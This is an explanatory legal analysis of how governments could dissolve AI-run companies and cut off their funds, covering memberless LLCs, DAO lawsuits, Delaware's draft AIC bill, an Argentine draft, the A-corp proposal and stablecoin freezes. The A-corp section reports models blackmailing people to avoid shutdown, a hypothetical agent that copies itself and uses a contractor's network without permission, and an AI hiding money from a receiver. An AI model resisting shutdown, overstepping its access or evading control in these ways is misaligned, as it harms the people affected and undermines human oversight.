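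His reply on definitions is convincing, but the shelf LLC is a weak precedent because it sits unused until it gets an owner. The New York section also weakens his argument. It gives the last member's representative time to continue the LLC and become a member, so a judge could easily read "another period" as more time to find a replacement, not as permission to go without one forever. Delaware's statute has a similar structure. The house example helps him only while nobody has been hurt. If the LLC had defrauded hundreds of customers, an attorney general would have an excellent reason to ask for its dissolution.

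| Step | Does it hold under present law? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a single-member LLC | Yes | Every state allows it |
| Letting software decide what the LLC does | Probably | Courts enforce very open-ended agreements |
| Transferring the software to the LLC | Yes | An LLC can own software |
| Leaving the LLC without members for up to 90 days | Yes, in states that follow the model act | The act dissolves it only after that |
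| Leaving it without members permanently | Uncertain, and doubtful in New York and Delaware | The model act's limit looks like a default, while the other two statutes look like grace periods |
| Having two LLCs own each other | Probably | Each LLC has a member |
| Preventing the state from dissolving the LLC | No | An operating agreement can't remove that power |

No court appears to have ruled on the permanent version. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* discusses statutes in Idaho and Utah that deny legal personhood to AI, but they probably don't settle the question, because under Bayern's approach the LLC holds the rights and the software has none.

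Bayern accepts that a state could sue to dissolve a memberless LLC, and that software unable to hire a lawyer would lose by default. The LLC's lack of members would matter more after the state won, because the receiver would have no owner to ask for the wallet's key and the judge would have nobody to threaten with jail. The founder might still be worth finding, because leaving the LLC doesn't excuse any wrong she committed while setting it up.

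### LoPucki and companies that move

LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a legal entity that software controls without human participation. A human may have written the software but must no longer be able to change it. He expects such entities to do best in crime, because they are hard to catch and impossible to punish, and he thinks governments would struggle to control them.

Companies controlled by algorithms would be hard to detect, because registries don't ask who or what makes a company's decisions. They could also move, since a company can usually convert into another type of entity, or transfer its registration to another state or country, while keeping its property and contracts. Finally, governments that sell charters compete for company fees and taxes, which supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. A state that banned algorithmic control would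 lose business to states that allowed it.

If LoPucki is right, a company may move to another jurisdiction before an attorney general wins a suit to revoke its charter. A Delaware court can cancel only a Delaware LLC's certificate, and an LLC can move long before a contested case like Northern Leasing's reaches a dissolution order.

Moving offers only a limited escape, though, because the company keeps its debts. To leave Delaware, an LLC must file a public document and agree that creditors can still serve it there, through the Secretary of State, over obligations from its time as a Delaware company. A judge can also forbid the move while the case is pending and put a receiver in charge of the property. LoPucki's argument is therefore strong when a state wants only to revoke the company's charter, but much weaker when the state has already frozen its money.

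His point about detection has held up better. When he wrote, the federal government collected no ownership reports from companies, and it again collects none from those formed in the United States.

### Serving papers on Ooki DAO

An agent, or the people behind it, might never form a company. American courts have faced this problem with decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are groups or funds run through rules coded on a blockchain. A DAO's token holders can usually vote on what it does, but the DAO may have no officers, address or registered agent.

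Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran a crypto trading platform through a company called bZeroX LLC. In August 2021 they transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, and Kistner told its supporters that regulators would then have nobody who could comply with their demands. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, considered the platform an illegal, unregistered exchange. In September 2022 it settled with the founders and their company for $250,000 and, on the same day, sued the DAO in federal court in California.

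The CFTC submitted the papers through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. Judge William Orrick approved this method in October. Several crypto groups then objected that software can't be a defendant and that the CFTC should have served individual token holders. Orrick found that the DAO clearly knew about the case, since people had discussed it in the forum. He also had the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner as token holders, and in December he ruled that the DAO had received proper service.

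He treated Ooki as an unincorporated association, which in California means two or more persons joined by consent for a common lawful purpose. The defendant was the group of token holders who governed the software. This reasoning would fail against an AI agent that has only a wallet and no human participants, because there would be no group to sue.

CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger had dissented, objecting that the agency defined the DAO's members as the people who had voted with their tokens. She argued that this could make someone liable for voting on an unrelated proposal, while an inactive holder with a larger stake could avoid liability. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants token holders to supervise the software they fund.

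Nobody appeared for the DAO, and in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment. He ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, permanently banned it from trading and registering, and ordered the DAO and any firm hosting its website to shut the site down. The CFTC's head of enforcement called the decision a "wake-up call" for people who hoped to avoid the law by using a DAO.

The case is a very useful precedent for regulators on service of process, but it is less encouraging about enforcement. The judgment was against the DAO and did not require any particular token holder to pay, and it is unclear whether the CFTC ever collected the money. A hosting firm could take down the website, but it had no power over the trading programs stored on the blockchain. It also helped that the CFTC already knew who the founders were, which may not be true in the next case.

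### Treating token holders as partners

In November 2021 a thief tricked a developer of the same platform into revealing his credentials and stole about $55 million in crypto. Users who had lost money brought a private lawsuit, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, against the DAO, its founders and several investors for negligence. They sought to make individuals pay by arguing that the DAO was a general partnership.

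Under American law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they never meant to. Each partner is personally liable for the partnership's debts. If a DAO with 1,000 equal partners owed $1 million, a creditor could in principle collect the whole sum from the richest partner, who would then have to recover the others' shares from them.

In March 2023 Judge Larry Burns let the main claims go ahead. The users had alleged that token holders could propose and vote on changes and share in the profits, which was enough at that stage to suggest a partnership. He dismissed the claims against two companies because the users had not alleged that either held tokens. The decision didn't establish that anyone was a partner or had been careless.

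Another California federal judge, Vince Chhabria, reached a similar result in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* in November 2024. He allowed claims against three investment firms to proceed because the plaintiff had alleged that they helped run the DAO, and dismissed the claims against a fourth because its alleged role was too small. Large investors are easy to find and can pay, so victims are likely to sue them first.

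The partnership theory would fit an AI agent that several people fund and profit from without forming a company. One person acting alone would not form a partnership, but a court could treat the business as hers and hold her directly liable. An LLC normally protects its owners from both kinds of liability. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several states have changed their business laws to accommodate companies run through code. The threat of partnership liability gives a DAO's backers a good reason to register such a company.

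Partnership liability is better at getting victims paid than at stopping software. A court could order a token holder to vote for a shutdown, but she may hold too few tokens to win the vote. If the founders have given up the power to change the program, even a unanimous vote would not stop it.

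## Termination rules in laws drafted for AI-run companies

Since 2021, Wyoming's Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Supplement, an addition to the state's LLC law, has let a DAO register as an LLC, which gives it a registered agent and its members limited liability. The original version allowed a DAO's code to manage the company only if the code could be updated. That condition helps anyone who later wants to shut the DAO down, because a court order to change the code achieves nothing if the people ordered to change it can't.

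Under the law, a DAO also dissolves if it goes a full year without approving a proposal or taking any action. The Wyoming Secretary of State can dissolve one that no longer has a lawful purpose.

The inactivity rule suits a group whose members have stopped participating, but it works badly for an AI agent whose owner has abandoned it. The agent may keep selling logos, and each sale is arguably an action that restarts the one-year period. The company would then dissolve only after the agent had already been idle for a year.

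### Delaware's draft bill

In July 2025 Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, signed a joint resolution to develop an AI "sandbox", according to Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). A sandbox is a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some rules for participating businesses. The draft bill that followed, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026. It would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), with a single owner, called the member, and an AI agent as its manager. The company would own the property and owe the debts, as an LLC does. The agent would not become a legal person, though Reyes reports that the European Union and others have considered giving AI agents that status.

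The draft is not yet law. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. Lawmakers will probably consider it when they return in January, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*. To pass, it needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that House Oversight Committee chair James Comer asked Meyer for documents on 26 October and warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI projects.

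To form an AIC, a company would apply to a committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the attorney general and the chief justice of the state's Supreme Court. If the committee approved, the applicant would become the AIC's member and have up to 24 months to test its agent. The AIC could test its service only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as entities, a term that excludes individuals. Read literally, this rule would stop an AIC from selling a logo to an individual. The exclusion may be a drafting mistake, since the draft also preserves the state's consumer protection laws.

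### Five ways to end an AIC

| Who ends it | Ground | Does a court decide? |
|---|---|---|
| The member | Any reason | No |
| Nobody, because it dissolves automatically | It has no member | No |
| The Sandbox Administrator, who is the Secretary of State or someone she appoints | Reasonable grounds to believe that the member has broken the law or gone outside the approved test, or is about to | No |
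| A creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general | Cause, such as unlawful activity, too little capital or 30 days without an AI agent | Yes, the Court of Chancery |
| The Secretary of State | Three years of unpaid tax | No |

The Administrator's power is by far the fastest. New York needed four years to get an order dissolving Northern Leasing, but the Administrator could suspend an AIC's member and order the AIC's dissolution on the same day. The grounds would include anything "contrary to public policy or harmful to the interests of this State". The member could appeal to the committee, but its chair is the Secretary of State, who would have made or delegated the decision. The draft allows no further appeal. This is unfair to a company that has done nothing wrong, although a court would probably still hear a claim that the state had violated the member's constitutional right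 to due process.

The wording could cause trouble in a contested case because the Administrator has to suspect the member of wrongdoing. A member whose agent had defrauded customers without its knowledge could argue that it had done nothing itself. The Administrator would reply that the member supplied the agent and that the harm to residents was enough, and would probably win, but adding a reference to the agent's conduct to the rule would settle the point.

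It is also unclear whether the Administrator is meant to have this power. The draft's chapter on AICs lists the events that dissolve one, and her order is not among them. The chapter is "subject in all respects" to the sandbox rules, so the order probably counts anyway. But Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, describe a weaker power, with officials suspending an AIC and then "ask[ing] the Court of Chancery to dissolve it". Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay founded Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, so their description is a good guide to what the sponsors intend.

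The state could get a court to dissolve an AIC more easily than an ordinary LLC, for which it has to prove abuse. Every AIC would have to file a reasonably detailed statement of its purpose, and a court could dissolve it for going beyond that statement. This brings back the narrow corporate purposes that made nineteenth-century charters easier to revoke. If an AIC formed to sell logos started trading crypto, the attorney general could ask for its dissolution on that ground alone. The member could try to avoid this by amending the statement, which the draft allows at any time, but the Administrator could still suspend the AIC for leaving the scope of its approved application.

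Unpaid tax would probably never end an AIC, because cancellation takes at least 41 months from formation and the act expires 36 months after the governor signs it, unless the legislature extends it. The tax is $1,000 a year, first due on 1 June of the year after formation, so even an AIC formed on 31 December would have five months before its first payment and three more years before cancellation. Unpaid tax is more useful as grounds for an injunction. If the Secretary of State refers an unpaid bill to the attorney general, the attorney general can ask the court on five days' notice to bar the AIC from all business until it pays, without the three-month wait that applies to an ordinary LLC.

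### A suspended AIC's timetable

Suppose the governor signs the bill on 1 July 2027 and the logo seller becomes an AIC in April 2028, with an LLC as its member. In early 2029, other businesses complain that they paid for logos and received nothing. The starting dates in the table are invented, but the periods between them come from the Delaware General Assembly draft.

| Date | What happens | Rule |
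|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2029 | The Administrator suspends the member and orders the AIC's dissolution | Immediate |
| 12 March 2029 | Known creditors receive written notice, and a newspaper publishes a general one | Both notices are optional |
| 10 July 2029 | Earliest deadline the AIC can set for known creditors' claims | At least 120 days after they receive the notice |
| 20 July 2029 | One creditor receives a letter rejecting its claim | No fixed date |
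| 18 October 2029 | That creditor's last day to sue | 90 days after the rejection arrives |
| 1 July 2030 | The act expires, unless the legislature extends it | 36 months after the governor signs |
| 12 March 2032 | Last day for most other claimants to sue | Three years after the newspaper notice |

The three-year period covers creditors the AIC did not know about and anyone the agent harms after the dissolution. In this example the period would outlast the act by 20 months, and the draft has no transitional rule for that. A court would probably let people pursue claims they already had, but the legislature could prevent the dispute by adding one sentence.

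The member would run the winding up, even though the Administrator had just suspended it for misconduct. It would collect the AIC's assets, pay the creditors and keep whatever remained. If it kept $12,000 and a customer brought a $40,000 claim a year later, the customer could recover at most $12,000 from it under the winding-up rules, and less if other late claimants shared that sum. The Court of Chancery could appoint a receiver instead, but only if someone asked and showed cause.

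During the winding up, the AIC could "continue to operate as a going concern for a reasonable time" to get the best price for its assets. This is sensible for a restaurant whose owner is looking for a buyer, but an AIC's most valuable asset may be an agent that is earning money, so the rule gives the member a reason to leave the agent running. The sandbox rules take priority over this one, so a suspension should prevent the AIC from continuing to operate, but a member's lawyer could argue otherwise.

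### Whether the agent has to stop

The draft deals with the software more fully than ordinary company law does. An applicant must swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" its AI agent at the end of the test, or earlier if officials suspend or revoke its participation. It must also describe the emergency measures it could use to stop unauthorised activity promptly. Before letting the test begin, the committee must decide whether the applicant's plan for ending it is good enough.

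These checks are useful, but they concern what the member could do. No clause requires the applicant to show that the shutdown works, gives officials their own means of stopping the agent, or requires the member to delete copies. If the test period ends and the member has not given notice that it will wind the test down, it must "immediately cease offering" its service. The section on suspension has no such requirement. A suspended member would lose its authority to run the test, so it would clearly be wrong to continue, but the draft sets no deadline for switching the agent off. The committee could add one through its rulemaking power.

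If the member refused to act, the state would need a court order. It would at least know whom to name, because every applicant has to accept the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts. Anyone who knowingly swore a false statement about the shutdown could also face prosecution.

The draft deals more directly with the opposite case, in which the software stops but the company survives. The member then has 30 days to appoint another AI agent and must run the business itself in the meantime. If the AIC still has no agent after 30 days, a court can dissolve it.

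### Who stands behind the member

Bayern's memberless company would not work as an AIC because an AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member. It does not get the 90 days that the model LLC act allows, and its operating agreement cannot change this. A member automatically loses its membership if it goes bankrupt or dissolves, which also ends the AIC. One AIC cannot own another.

But the company that owns the AIC could still have no human owners. The chapter on AICs allows an individual to be the member, but the sandbox rules take priority and allow only companies and other entities organised in Delaware, including LLCs. Bayern and LoPucki both think that two LLCs that own each other can exist without human owners. If they are right, one of those LLCs could apply to be the member of an AIC.

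The draft requires the applicant to name an individual as its point of contact with the committee, and to give the registered agent contact details for a "member representative", who must be a living person. Neither has to own any part of the business or control it, so the member could hire someone just to answer the telephone. The committee would be the main safeguard, because it could question the applicant about its staff and refuse to approve a company with nobody in charge.

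That safeguard is weaker after approval. If the human owners of the member LLC lost interest six months later, the AIC would still have a member on paper, and its agent could keep trading. The state would have to learn from periodic reports, an unpaid bill or a complaint that nobody was supervising the agent.

### Reaching the agent or shielding its owner

Supporters argue that giving an AI agent a legal form makes it easier to hold accountable. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that a ban would fail, and that AI-run businesses would move abroad or onto "anonymous infrastructure" if they had no lawful way to operate in the United States. They argue that a company gives victims something to sue. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee that studied the idea, told a June meeting that agents were already making transactions with no clear party to hold accountable, according to Spotlight Delaware,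 a local news site.

Several clauses support their argument. Before dealing with a customer, an AIC must disclose its member's name and contact details, its registration number, the end date of the test and where to complain. Its public certificate must name the member, which an ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate does not have to do. The draft also presumes that an AI agent intends its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily careful person would have foreseen. A victim could therefore bring a claim that depends on intent without having to argue over whether software can have intent. The draft further presumes that the agent knows any fact it can derive from its training, which would cover a great deal for a modern language model.

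Critics object that AI-run companies would shield their owners from liability. WHYY quotes David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who worries about "outsourcing liability", and Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia, who finds no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies might cause. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the protection for owners too generous, according to TechSpot. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet from liability". He also mentions another scholar, Ann Lipton, who doubts that the AIC would give owners the protection they expect.

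Patibanda-Sanchez answers that the state wants to define where liability falls. The draft sets some limits on the liability shield. A member is liable if it uses the AIC for fraud or for an act it should have known was illegal, or if it lets the AIC do business it should have known was outside the stated purpose.

The capital rules could make the liability shield much weaker than the critics assume. An AIC is adequately capitalised only if its assets exceed its debts plus a minimum set by the Secretary of State. Suppose the minimum is $50,000, and an AIC with $70,000 in assets loses a lawsuit for $200,000. It now needs more than $250,000 in assets. The draft requires the member to contribute whatever keeps the AIC adequately capitalised, and it lets a creditor enforce that duty. On this reading, the winner of the lawsuit could make the member pay in more than $180,000, and limited liability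 would protect the member very little.

However, another clause provides that the member does not owe the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. A court would have to reconcile the two rules, and it is unclear which would prevail.

Even a creditor who won that argument might collect nothing. The member is a company, so its human owners have their own limited liability. The applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but the draft doesn't expressly require it to stay that way. If the member LLC had paid out its money to its owners, the creditor would need to recover those payments or pierce a second corporate veil. This risk is the best argument for the critics' view, and the legislature could address it by requiring insurance or a guarantee from a named person.

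A different weakness in the supporters' case is that nobody has to use an AIC. Quinn describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna has set prices, chosen stock and hired staff since April. The shop did not need a new kind of company. The draft's principal author, the lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to join the sandbox. But an ordinary Delaware LLC already has a shield, pays a much lower annual tax, and has no committee supervising it. Most applicants will be businesses that are willing to accept supervision or need an exemption from some state rule. The draft does nothing to stop a fraudster from continuing to use an LLC or a wallet.

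Delaware also has money at stake. Taxes and fees on companies supply about a third of its revenue, more than $2 billion a year, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI commission that a successful new form would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Her department declined to tell WHYY whether the state was paying Norm Ai or what agreements the two had signed. The application records would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. These facts don't make the proposal a bad one, but they are a reason to want independent evidence from the trial. But the committee that approves the companies would also write the final report on them.

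### Argentina's automated companies

President Javier Milei's government in Argentina has drafted a broader rule, with no trial period or approval committee. Article 14 of its proposed general companies law, the *Ley General de Sociedades*, covers any company that does business through AI agents or other autonomous systems and needs no human staff for ordinary operations. The company would have to declare this in its articles, include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and pay out of its own assets for any damage its systems caused. The text is a preliminary draft (*anteproyecto*) and has no legal force unless Congress passes it.

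Article 14 doesn't require a minimum level of capital or a sworn statement like Delaware's about shutting the agent down. Officials would find it hard to add such conditions later, because Article 2 forbids registries and regulators to issue decisions that restrict or place conditions on what the law allows. Delaware's committee, by contrast, could write a shutdown rule itself.

The Argentine draft would make it easier to find somebody responsible. A company's articles would have to identify its members, with their tax details and addresses, and anyone could read its registry file for free. A company without a physical office would have to register an electronic address, and any notice sent there would bind it. The draft would also ban hidden owners and people who lend their names to someone else's company, and make them liable without limit if the company cannot pay, which would discourage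 people from acting as fronts for an agent.

A member doesn't have to be human, however. Article 24 lets companies own other companies, and lets one single-member company be the sole owner of another. An investigator might have to follow a chain of automated companies to find a person.

The dissolution rule is severe but covers few cases. A judge can dissolve a company with a lawful purpose if its main and continuing activity is criminal business. The judge can act with or without a request and does not have to wait for a criminal conviction. A court-appointed liquidator then pays the debts, and anything left goes to the state for public education, while in Delaware it would go to the member. The members and managers are also personally liable for the company's debts and the harm it has caused. Members who prove that they acted in good faith avoid both the loss of the remaining assets and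 the personal liability.

An agent set up to sell fake investments would clearly meet this test. But if the logo agent delivered nine orders out of ten and invented excuses for the rest, Article 17 would probably not apply, however many customers it had cheated, because its main business would be lawful. Careless harm would not count either, because the article covers only criminal activities. The owner of a neglected agent might also persuade a judge that she acted in good faith, since she knew nothing about the fraud.

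A victim could turn instead to Article 3, under which a court can disregard the company and hold its members liable if someone has used it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights. The victim would not have to prove intent to defraud or cause harm, which suits a case in which software made all the decisions. Article 3 would help the victim get paid, but it applies only to the dispute before the court and would leave the company in existence.

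### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans would own and AIs would run. It would give the AI itself something to lose.

In their opening example, a user asks an AI agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a network mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility.

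They think the law needs two kinds of identification here. "Thin" identity connects each act to a human, much as a bank links an account to a customer. "Thick" identity picks out the AI that acted, treating it as a lasting unit with its own coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the right AI. They compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Suing Walmart may make sense, but nobody would want a legal system that could not also punish the employee.

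The A-corp deals with thin identity through its ownership rules and a digital certificate:

1. The law requires every A-corp to have identifiable human owners.
2. An owner gives the A-corp's certificate to an AI manager.
3. The manager can pass limited powers to other AIs, for example permission to spend $500 on hosting but not to borrow money.
4. An act without the certificate has no legal effect on the A-corp.

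An official who saw the certificate on a contract could trace it to a person, who might be liable if she could reasonably have prevented the harm. This requirement is stricter than the Delaware draft, which places another company between the AIC and any human. It would not cover an agent that acted without a certificate, although a bank or supplier could refuse to deal with such an agent.

Thick identity would come from property. An AI needs money, energy and especially computing power to do almost anything, and an A-corp would own these on its behalf. An A-corp that has $25,000 and spends $1,000 a month on computing can run for 25 months, but only for five if it harms someone and pays $20,000 in damages. An AI manager with goals for the next two years would therefore have a reason to avoid the harm. It would also be careful about sharing control, because an AI with different goals could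 waste the money or break the law at the A-corp's expense. A-corps that shared control with the wrong AIs would run out of money, so the survivors would tend to be those whose AIs had the same goals.

An A-corp that ran out of money could no longer pay for computing, so its AIs would stop running. The A-corp is unusual among these proposals because taking its money is meant to shut down its software as well as satisfy creditors.

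The argument works only if the AI has goals that last beyond its present task, can foresee a legal penalty, and cares enough about the lost resources to change its behaviour. An agent told to sell as many logos as possible by Friday has little reason to worry about a judgment next year. Arbel and colleagues argue that current models already have goals of a kind, because training that rewards success on long tasks seems to make models both able and inclined to pursue objectives. They also cite experiments in which models tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

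That evidence supports their premise, but an AI that strongly wants to keep its computing power has as much reason to hide money before a receiver arrives as it has to obey the law. Safety researchers usually treat this drive for resources as a source of risk. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge the risk but think the law can use the drive as leverage. Whether they are right depends largely on how often an AI would get caught. LoPucki, who wants to ban algorithms from running businesses, expects them to be very hard to catch.

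The penalty also works only if the AI has no other source of support. An agent with a secret wallet, or a sympathetic human who pays for its server, would lose much less when its A-corp failed. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and suggest that the law require an A-corp for access to things AIs can't easily do without, such as American markets and computing power. Then even an agent that didn't care about penalties would stop running once its A-corp could no longer pay for computing.

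## Freezing bank accounts and crypto wallets

An attorney general can try to stop an ordinary LLC's AI agent much as the A-corp proposal would, by cutting off the money that pays for its computing. Her chances of success depend on where the LLC keeps that money. A bank can stop payments within hours of receiving a court order, but nobody can freeze bitcoin in a self-custodied wallet.

### Bank accounts

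Bank accounts are the easiest to freeze because banks hold the money themselves and must obey local courts. Banks must also check who owns each account, watch for suspicious payments, and report them to FinCEN without telling the customer. Investigators may therefore already have a report on an LLC whose payments look nothing like the business its owner described.

A private creditor usually has to win her case before she can freeze the defendant's account. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal judge can't freeze a defendant's money just to make sure there is enough left to pay damages later. State laws make some exceptions. New York, for example, lets a creditor attach property before judgment if the defendant is hiding it to avoid paying. English courts are more willing to freeze assets before trial, and will do so if there is a real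 risk that the defendant will get rid of them.

A state suing over fraud can get a freeze much more easily. It normally asks the court to order the victims' money returned, and it can argue that none will be left to return unless a judge preserves it now. The judge can issue a short-term order before the LLC has heard about the case. Once the bank has the order, it risks contempt if it lets any money out.

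Judges often allow a defendant to keep paying ordinary business expenses during a freeze, so that a lawful business can survive until trial. For an AI agent's LLC, those expenses include the server bill, so this exception would keep the agent running. The attorney general would have to ask the judge to leave the exception out of the freeze order.

Appointing a receiver lets the state do more than a freeze does, because the receiver can revoke the agent's access, use the account statements to find out who has been paying it, and refund customers.

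The bank can also close the account on its own initiative, which most account agreements allow at any time. A bank that suspects fraud may do so long before an attorney general files a case. Closure stops the agent's payments, but the bank normally returns the balance to the company, which can deposit it elsewhere. Closure can also be unfair to an honest business, because the bank often can't explain its reasons without revealing that it has reported the customer.

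### Crypto on an exchange

When a customer keeps crypto at an exchange, the exchange holds the keys, so a court can order it to block the account much as it would order a bank to. American exchanges must also identify their customers. Since 2024, British police have been able to ask a court to freeze a crypto wallet if a firm with a UK connection administers it.

The same orders apply to crypto, but crypto moves faster than money in a bank. A customer can withdraw it from an exchange in minutes, at any hour, and the exchange can't recall it. In October 2026 thieves took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) reports that the next day Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a firm that traces crypto, said recovery now depended on finding the funds at exchanges in time for authorities to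 secure them.

Ordinary cases move more slowly. AMLBot's *$650,000 USDT Stolen While The Owner Was Traveling* describes a theft in which part of the money reached an exchange between the second and eighth days, and the exchange blocked it after the victim and AMLBot, a tracing company, warned it. AMLBot sells tracing services and chose which case to publish, so the usual result is probably worse.

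An exchange with no American office or assets may also ignore an American state court. The attorney general would then have to ask the exchange's own government for help, which can take months.

### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

A stablecoin is a crypto token tied to a currency, usually the dollar. An agent can hold a stablecoin in its own wallet, but the issuer can still block its transfer. The two largest, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation (Weeks and Kharif, 2026, *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*). Most x402 payments, the tiny machine payments described earlier, are in USDC.

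USDT is a token run by a blockchain program that records how much each address holds. To pay someone, the holder signs an instruction with the wallet's key, and the program moves the balance. The issuer can add any address to the program's blacklist. The holder can still sign transfers after that, but the program rejects them. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021) notes that a blacklisted address can no longer send USDT but can still receive it. An agent's customers could therefore keep paying into a frozen wallet, where the money would accumulate for its creditors.

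A freeze applies to an address regardless of who owns it, so the state has to identify each address separately. Freezing a shared address can hurt innocent people. *CeFi vs. DeFi* gives the example of a trading pool, where a freeze would block every user's USDT along with the criminal's.

Freezing a wallet doesn't return the money to anyone. Tether can also destroy the tokens in a frozen wallet and issue the same number to the police or the victim. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that Tether has reissued $1.1 billion this way, while Circle says it can't do this. Either company's freeze is enough for someone who only wants to stop an AI agent.

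### What the GENIUS Act requires

The U.S. *GENIUS Act* (2025), which takes effect by 18 January 2027, turns this ability into a legal duty. An American company may issue a payment stablecoin only if it "has the technological capability to comply, and will comply" with any lawful order to seize, freeze, burn or block its tokens. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to appeal.

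American exchanges are not allowed to offer a foreign company's stablecoin unless that company can and will obey such orders. This matters for Tether, which is based in El Salvador. Issuers must also follow the anti-money-laundering rules that apply to banks.

If Circle really can't "burn", or destroy, tokens in someone else's wallet, it can't comply with an order to do so, and the Act would bar it from issuing USDC. ICIJ reports that Circle and federal prosecutors have agreed in general terms on an alternative that may solve this problem, in which Circle permanently freezes the stolen tokens and the victims apparently receive new ones.

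The Act has a serious gap for state attorneys general. It defines a lawful order as one "issued or promulgated under Federal law", so a freeze that a state judge grants under a state fraud statute doesn't seem to count. The order must also be "final", so an issuer could argue that even a federal judge's temporary order doesn't qualify. The Act also requires issuers to be able to block transactions that violate state law, but it doesn't expressly require them to block those transactions when a state court orders it.

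State courts still have their ordinary power over companies within their jurisdiction, but a Wisconsin case shows that recovering stolen tokens can be harder than freezing them. In August 2025, a county court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 stolen USDC, and Circle complied immediately. In December, a judge ordered it to invalidate those tokens and send new ones to the sheriff. Circle refused, and prosecutors charged it with a misdemeanour. It responded that it couldn't carry out the warrant and that the court had no jurisdiction over it.

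The Act calls exchanges and similar firms "digital asset service providers". The term does not cover blockchain protocols, the people who validate transactions on them, or software that lets people hold their own keys.

### How often issuers freeze, and how fast

AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* counted freezes on the Ethereum and Tron blockchains. The table also includes the amounts Weeks and Kharif report for the Binance theft.

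| | Tether (USDT) | Circle (USDC) |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses frozen, 2023–2025 | 7,268 | 372 |
| Value frozen, 2023–2025 | $3.29 billion | $109 million |
| Average per address | About $453,000 | About $293,000 |
| Frozen after the Binance theft, October 2026 | More than $1.5 billion | $1.1 billion |

Tether has since begun freezing funds faster. By mid-2026 it had frozen 4,858 addresses and more than $2.24 billion in twelve months, according to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* The largest freeze before the Binance theft was probably in January 2026, when Tether blocked $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company, as *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) reports. Tether also freezes much smaller sums, such as the 24.35 million USDT it blocked on 9 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT*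 (2026).

These averages are discouraging for anyone trying to freeze a small agent's funds. Issuers do freeze small sums, but they focus mostly on large thefts, so a request about a wallet holding $7,000 may have to wait.

The gap between the two companies comes mainly from policy. Tether often freezes addresses at the request of police, without a court order. BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, found that Tether had blacklisted 17 addresses linked to Hamas before the seizure orders became public. Circle has generally waited for a court or law enforcement to tell it to act. When hackers took $285 million (Fortune, 2026) from the trading platform Drift in April 2026, Circle ignored pleas to freeze the stolen USDC. Bankless' *Circle CEO Defends Much-Critiqued Response to Drift Hack* quotes Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, as calling it a "moral quandary" to let companies decide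 when to step in. But CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* points out that Circle's terms already let it block an address "in its sole discretion".

Tether's record supports Allaire's point about power. According to EMM Legal, only 3.6% of blacklisted Tether addresses have ever been removed from the list, and Tether has destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025. An owner can appeal a court decision she thinks is mistaken, but if Tether freezes her wallet after a phone call from a detective, she mostly has to persuade Tether to unfreeze it.

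The published evidence on delay comes from individual cases, and the Binance theft is the best documented. Chowdhary (2026), in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*, gives most of the times, all in New York on 29 October:

- just after 4pm, the thieves began to empty Binance's wallets;
- at 4:38pm Taylor Monahan, a security researcher, contacted Tether;
- at 5:05pm Circle froze 823 million USDC at a single address, according to the blockchain record that Whale Alert (2026) published;
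- by 5:25pm both companies had announced freezes, which together came to more than $2.3 billion.

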